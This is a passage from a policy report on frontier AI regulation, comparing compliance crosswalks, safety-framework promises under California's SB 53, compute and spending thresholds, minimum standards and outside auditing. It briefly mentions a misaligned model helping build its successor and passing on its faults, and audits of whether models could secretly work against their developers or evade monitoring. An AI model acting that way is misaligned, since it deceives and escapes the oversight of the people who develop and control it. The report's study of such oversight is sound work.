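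| Protection of the weights | Must meet a minimum goal | Must match the company's own description | Evidence of security controls |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses how far outsiders were involved | Can inform the risk assessment |

California accepts a system card as the published summary, so a developer can write one full assessment for the EU and put a shorter version in the card. Where the requirements differ, the developer should plan around the stricter one. For example, CSIS reports that the EU requires companies to keep compliance documents for ten years, while American bills generally require the model's lifetime plus five years. For a model in service for eight years, the American period would be longer.

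Published crosswalks, which match parts of one document with parts of another, can help with this. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than ten, many of them by outside organisations. Microsoft supplied the one between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other.

Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts, matches ISO's guidance on assessing a system's effects on individuals and groups with at least 15 of the outcomes in NIST's framework, including those on fairness and the costs of errors. A company that did this assessment well would have evidence for all of those outcomes.

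But matched requirements may not be equivalent. One of NIST's outcomes is that a company demonstrates its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. The crosswalk matches this with ISO text on event logs, monitoring, testing and risk assessment. A company could do all four and have good evidence for its ISO auditor, but still find that its system is unsafe and so not achieve NIST's outcome.

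The crosswalk also has more mundane faults. It uses the final draft of the ISO standard instead of the published edition, and it labels the same item "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. The only entry on NIST's list that mentions the AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. NIST also hosts a newer mapping to ISO/IEC 23894, revised in August 2025, but it maps only NIST's four broad functions, which is too coarse for checking individual duties.

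Comparisons of laws also go out of date. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) warned companies in January that the remaining differences could affect them, but New York's governor didn't sign the final amendments until March. The law firm Freshfields also advises companies covered by both SB 53 and the AI Act to plan for the differences as well as the overlap.

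METR's more recent comparison simplifies an important difference between SB 53 and the Code. It describes both as requiring developers to assess and mitigate risks, but under SB 53 the developer's own framework determines most of what that means in practice. METR does caution that its summary is no substitute for the legal texts.

Dhiman gives a more general reason why crosswalks fail: the AI Act regulates a system according to its purpose, NIST's framework organises the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation. If the lending company found almost no bias in its tests, it might assess the risk as low, but the product would still be legally high-risk because the Act lists credit scoring. Dhiman therefore recommends recording each verdict separately but keeping one set of evidence. For a credit-scoring system, that set would include model documentation, bias and performance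 tests, decision logs and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

This approach sounds sensible and should save work, but Dhiman hasn't tested it at real companies, and he leaves measuring the reduction in duplicated work to future research. It also can't connect a capability threshold to an ISO/IEC 42001 requirement, because that standard contains no capability thresholds.

### The legal risk of a precise promise

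Suppose Heron's framework promises a trial with 100 volunteers every six months, and one trial is three weeks late because too few people signed up. The developer has broken its framework, and California can fine it. If it had promised only to "test regularly", the delay would hardly matter.

Acting in good faith might not protect a developer that fails to follow its own framework. SB 53 has a good-faith exception, but in the text on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* it applies only to the ban on misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), so a three-week delay probably wouldn't lead to the maximum of $1 million.

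The risk of breaking a promise grows with the number of promises. Suppose a framework contains ten promises that outsiders can check, and the developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping each one in a given year. The developer then has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one that year. With 20 promises, the chance is about 64%. A lawyer might well suggest reducing this risk by weakening the wording, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

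The fines alone are a weak reason to do that. With ten such promises, the developer would break one every two years on average. Even at the maximum penalty, its fines would average $500,000 a year, or 0.025% of its revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost it more.

SB 53 also requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards. The developer could write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, which would give customers a lot of information but might turn failures in the standard's 38 controls into breaches of the framework. Writing that it "considers relevant standards" would be safer but much less informative.

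Vague wording doesn't give complete protection either. Wording that OpenAI calls ambiguous still led to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. California's later lawsuit relies partly on the company's broader assurances about its testing, so a company with a cautiously worded framework could still be sued over confident statements elsewhere.

A developer can also legally change its framework if a promise in it proves impractical, as long as it publishes its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. He has a point, but people would soon stop trusting the promises of a company that kept rewriting them.

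Precise promises are also more useful to staff. According to METR, SB 53 protects California-based employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, which can include violating its published safety policy. An engineer who knows that a promised trial never happened has a clear case to report, but one who thinks the testing wasn't "appropriate" may decide that reporting it isn't worth the risk.

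Heron's developer could get most of these benefits with less legal risk by committing to complete the trial before each major release instead of every six months. Customers would still know that the trial had to happen, and a shortage of volunteers would delay the release without putting the company in breach.

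## What does a regulator gain or lose by relying on one instrument?

A regulator that relies on one instrument has a simpler job but will miss problems it could find with another. Compute thresholds are easy to apply but are a poor measure of what a model can do. Capability thresholds address the danger directly, but developers hold most of the evidence. Benchmark scores are easy to compare but also easy to manipulate. A company can meet a compliance standard and still sell a dangerous model. A regulator would do better to use several instruments in sequence, starting with a simple filter to select the companies or models worth examining.

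### Five criteria

| Criterion | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Benchmark score | Compliance standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider verify it? | Partly | Rarely | Yes, if the questions and harness are public | Yes, with access to records |
| Can it change quickly? | Fairly quickly in the EU, slowly in US states | Yes, within weeks | Yes, within months | No, it can take years |
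| Does it cover unforeseen dangers? | Partly, by picking out large models | No | No | Partly, through an open-ended search |
| Can a regulator enforce it? | Yes | Only if it is legally binding and precise | Yes, if a law sets a pass mark | Yes, for procedures |
| Is it easy to game? | Moderately | Yes | Yes | Yes, by box-ticking |

Outsiders can verify a public benchmark score by rerunning the test. To verify compliance with a standard, they need the company's records, which not every law lets them see. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Capability thresholds are even harder to verify because the developer usually designs and runs the tests.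 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* lists external verifiability among compute's advantages, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has tested how accurate compute reports are when a company is trying to deceive the regulator.

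Developers can rewrite their capability thresholds within weeks, which helps when a threshold is wrong but also lets them weaken it. Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark fairly quickly, although any law that named the old one would also have to change. International standards take years to change. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold without a new act of parliament, but the threshold doesn't adjust automatically. In California, the legislature has to vote on any change to the state's threshold.

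None of the four instruments covers unforeseen dangers well. A benchmark measures only what its designers thought to test, and somebody has to identify a danger before setting a capability threshold for it. OpenAI had no such threshold for the problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Compliance standards do better because they can require a search for new risks. Compute thresholds are underrated here because a regulator can use one to pick out the largest models without knowing in advance what might be wrong with them, though somebody still has to examine those models.

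Rules are easiest to enforce when they set a number or a deadline. China already sets pass marks for chatbots' answers. A court could easily decide whether a company had missed a 72-hour deadline, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a model gave a novice "meaningful" help. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much a developer can argue about the wording of its own framework.

Developers can game all four instruments. They can choose a weak harness for a dangerous-capability benchmark, or set a capability threshold too high to matter. With compliance standards, a company can produce the right documents without changing how it works. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could similarly become a "checkbox exercise". Evading a compute threshold usually takes some technical effort, but creative accounting may be enough for a company near the threshold.

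### Compute as a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues that a regulator needs a filter to decide which models to test. If the law relied on direct tests of dangerous capabilities alone, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that obviously pose no risk, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. Transformer proposes testing every model above a compute threshold but restricting only those found to be dangerous.

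A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At that rate the number would nearly double each year, and a law meant for a handful of models would cover hundreds. Raising the threshold would reduce the number covered, but it would also exempt smaller models that can do what today's largest ones can.

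Maldonado would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. This would describe the dangerous models better, but it can't replace the filter that selects which models to test. Without a filter, somebody would have to run expensive tests on each new model to find out whether the law covers it.

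A threshold can also miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers. Existing thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer, although a model often does better when it uses more.

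Even training compute depends on what is counted. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on failed attempts and 10²⁵ on generating artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the American threshold. If either of the smaller amounts doesn't count, the model is exempt. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from oversight.

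### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, which would avoid most of these accounting questions. Its example law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and Ball has since joined OpenAI.

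Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI development is more like banking than pharmaceuticals. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. At an AI developer, for example, an insider could corrupt the safety tests, or a misaligned model could help build the next one and pass on its faults.

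A law that covered only the safety of released models would not have addressed the failure behind the attack on Hugging Face, which was in how OpenAI ran its research.

A spending threshold would also cover a company that builds powerful models with little training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly below the usual compute threshold. Legislators wouldn't need to update a spending threshold as often either, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

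One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Their reply is fairly convincing for deliberate splits, but less so for a large technology company that uses the same engineers and data centres for advertising, search and AI, because somebody would have to decide how much of the cost counts as AI research.

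Their proposed law for billion-dollar developers would miss dangerous models built by smaller companies, such as a $10 million model that could help someone make a pathogen. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the law would still be necessary because the leading companies would pose distinctive risks. They also argue that society would need to invest heavily in its defences.

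Before the paper appeared, Transformer had objected that the money spent on a model predicts its performance less well than training compute does. But a company's total research budget is meant to show whether the company is a frontier developer, so the budget doesn't have to predict any one model's performance.

The venture capital firm a16z also wants a threshold based on the company, but it prefers revenue as the measure. *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that thresholds based on compute or training cost are unlikely to protect small companies. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in exempting them. The start-up with rich investors in the comparison of laws had $50 million in revenue. If it spent $1.5 billion on research, a revenue threshold would exempt it, but a threshold based on research spending would cover it. The research threshold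 seems better in this case, since a company with that budget can afford to write a safety framework.

California's SB 53 is already a compromise between the two approaches. It uses compute and revenue to decide which companies it covers, but many of its duties concern the company itself, including how the company governs its safety work and uses its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a mixture like this as a sensible intermediate step.

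### The dispute over a common floor

Once a regulator has decided which companies to cover, it has to choose between accepting their own thresholds and setting a minimum for everyone. Anterola and colleagues make the most detailed case for a minimum. They argue that it would let outsiders compare companies, give auditors a standard to check against, and reduce the pressure on careful companies to match careless ones. They say a company can currently release a model quickly and still claim that its safety commitments resemble its competitors', because nobody can compare the thresholds.

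ARI wants a legal minimum for safety practices, and its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's practices to be adequate for the risks. This is largely true of the American states but less so of the EU. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also want tighter rules. Both repeated their calls on 30 November and pointed to their own recent pauses, according to Grande (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

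The main argument against setting a floor now is that nobody knows enough to set it well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), another Carnegie report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. It predicts that California will need stronger measures later, so its disagreement with ARI is partly about timing.

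Two other concerns follow from CSIS's comparison of laws. CSIS values the American states as places to try out different rules, and a common floor might discourage such experiments. If the measures governments already share are only the minimum everyone could accept, a floor that needs everyone's agreement could be just as low.

Immature measures are a serious concern. If legislators had based a cyber threshold on Cybench in 2025, when researchers were using it in their risk models, the threshold would have depended on a saturated benchmark by the following summer. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting the duty in the law and letting a technical body choose and replace the tests.

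The concern about a low floor also has some support, since the floor that Anterola and colleagues propose for automated AI research would require little more of companies than they had already accepted. But a low floor doesn't make anyone less safe unless companies or legislators treat it as sufficient. Even a low one would help in areas such as cyberattacks, where Anthropic has no threshold.

A federal minimum standard probably wouldn't end useful experimentation, since companies and states could still be stricter. A law that also caps how strict rules can be is a greater threat, as the draft Great American AI Act would do by overriding state laws. But a federal minimum doesn't have to override them.

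### Is there a race to the bottom?

The case for a floor is stronger if competition is already driving safety standards down. Anterola and colleagues argue that it is, mostly from incentives. They also quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind on how much each company's precautions depend on what the others do. These statements show that the companies take the problem seriously, but not that any company has lowered its standards because another did.

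ARI makes the stronger claim that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the clearest example. Competition was part of its reasoning, but Anthropic was responding to a race it expected, not matching a rival that had already lowered its standards.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its framework's exception for competitors' releases. This is only weak evidence against a race to lower standards, because companies can lower them in less visible ways, such as through their judgements of marginal risk.

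Some AI companies raised their safety standards in 2026. Google DeepMind added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring at considerable cost. After Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give them "employee-like access". This looks more like companies competing to raise standards, although the programme OpenAI announced in November was more limited than Altman's promise. Accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity probably explain much of the improvement.

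Competition seems to have weakened one kind of commitment, the firm promise to stop, but the evidence doesn't show a general decline in which one company's weaker standards lead others to weaken theirs. Researchers could test for one by recording whether each change to each framework made it stricter or weaker, then checking whether companies tended to weaken theirs after a rival did, but nobody seems to have done this yet. Even without a general decline, a regulator could still want a minimum standard so that outsiders can compare and audit the companies.

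### Five routes to a floor

| Route | What it needs | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A code backed by law | A regulator willing to decide what is inadequate | The EU's Code is in use, and the Commission can impose fines |
| International standards | Agreement on stable requirements, then years of drafting | The Commission had requested none for general-purpose models by October |
| Mutual recognition | Similar laws and trust in each other's checks | Some American states can accept equivalent federal rules |
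| Joint testing by national institutes | Access to models, shared methods and enough staff | British and American institutes test models by agreement with developers |
| Agreement among developers | Participation by every leading company, and outside checks | Six companies have set dates for carrying out the White House accord |

The EU's Code has come furthest, because it combines detailed steps with a regulator that can punish companies for breaking the underlying law. But signatories decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, so the Code doesn't yet set a minimum standard for capability thresholds. The Commission could set one gradually by rejecting particular thresholds as too high, but it would need technical staff who can defend those decisions in court.

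International standards could make that process more uniform, but they are updated too slowly to contain the thresholds themselves, so they would have to be limited to requirements that change little.

With mutual recognition, Heron's developer could submit one assessment and have several governments accept it. Illinois comes close to this domestically with its provision for equivalent federal standards. The EU and the United States don't seem to have a comparable arrangement for frontier models. Recognition would save the developer work, but it wouldn't raise standards by itself. If one government accepted weak assessments, companies could go there first and use the result everywhere else.

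Joint testing could give regulators a common measurement before they agree on a common threshold. CSIS reports that CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the two institutes has found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. If both institutes ran the same cyber range with the same harness and number of attempts, their results would be much easier to compare than the developers' own. But developers can withdraw from voluntary arrangements, and they don't have to act on either institute's results.

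Developers can act fastest if they agree among themselves. The signatories of the White House accord met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates. But if each of the six companies writes its own standards, the minimums could all differ.

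Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation (ARI, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's appeared on 2 June, in the same week as the draft Great American AI Act. Companies that help write a minimum standard will probably choose one they can already meet, so legislators would need advice from people who don't work for those companies.

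Joint testing seems the most useful step for now, because every other route depends on measurements that outsiders trust. It would also be relatively easy to reverse if the tests turned out to be poor.

### Who should check?

The developer has to do the first checks, because it knows the model best and can test it during training. But it also wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work. They add that even a sincere safety team can share its colleagues' blind spots.

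A paid auditor brings an outside perspective and can see confidential information that a company couldn't publish, but may become financially dependent on the companies it audits. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after accounting scandals, missed or ignored enormous problems. Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. AI auditors will find this hard to avoid because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with six equal clients would lose a sixth of its income if it offended one of them.

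A public body doesn't depend on the developer's fees and can have legal powers to demand information. But it may struggle to hire enough experts, and governments have political interests. ARI claims that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" by August 2026. If so, a developer couldn't know what it had to fix, and the public couldn't tell whether the decisions were based on safety.

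Brundage and colleagues recommend private auditors under public supervision. Their model is American financial auditing, in which private firms audit companies and a separate board oversees the auditors. An equivalent body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is sensible, but some of the people behind it work for organisations that would gain business or influence from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

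One proposal for AI audits sets out four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the next level, they see more confidential information and look more broadly at the company. The proposal calls for the leading developers to reach this second level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

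OpenAI's new programme shows how far practice is from that goal. In November 2026 the company gave four organisations access to some of its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work is valuable, and some of it happens early enough to affect a model before release.

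But OpenAI controls much of the access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

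The restriction on employees is the most worrying one. An employee who thinks a test was badly run may not want to say so if the company will know. An auditor with legal powers wouldn't need OpenAI's permission to hear from that employee. OpenAI may come to accept such a system, since CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company supports mandatory outside reviews.

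Different checks suit different organisations. A government institute is better placed to test whether a model could help someone build weapons, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. An accredited private auditor could check whether the company ran its tests properly, followed its framework and reported its incidents. The developer would still do most of the daily monitoring.

From 2028, developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors. The law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The state could prevent this by collecting the fees and assigning each developer an auditor from an accredited list.
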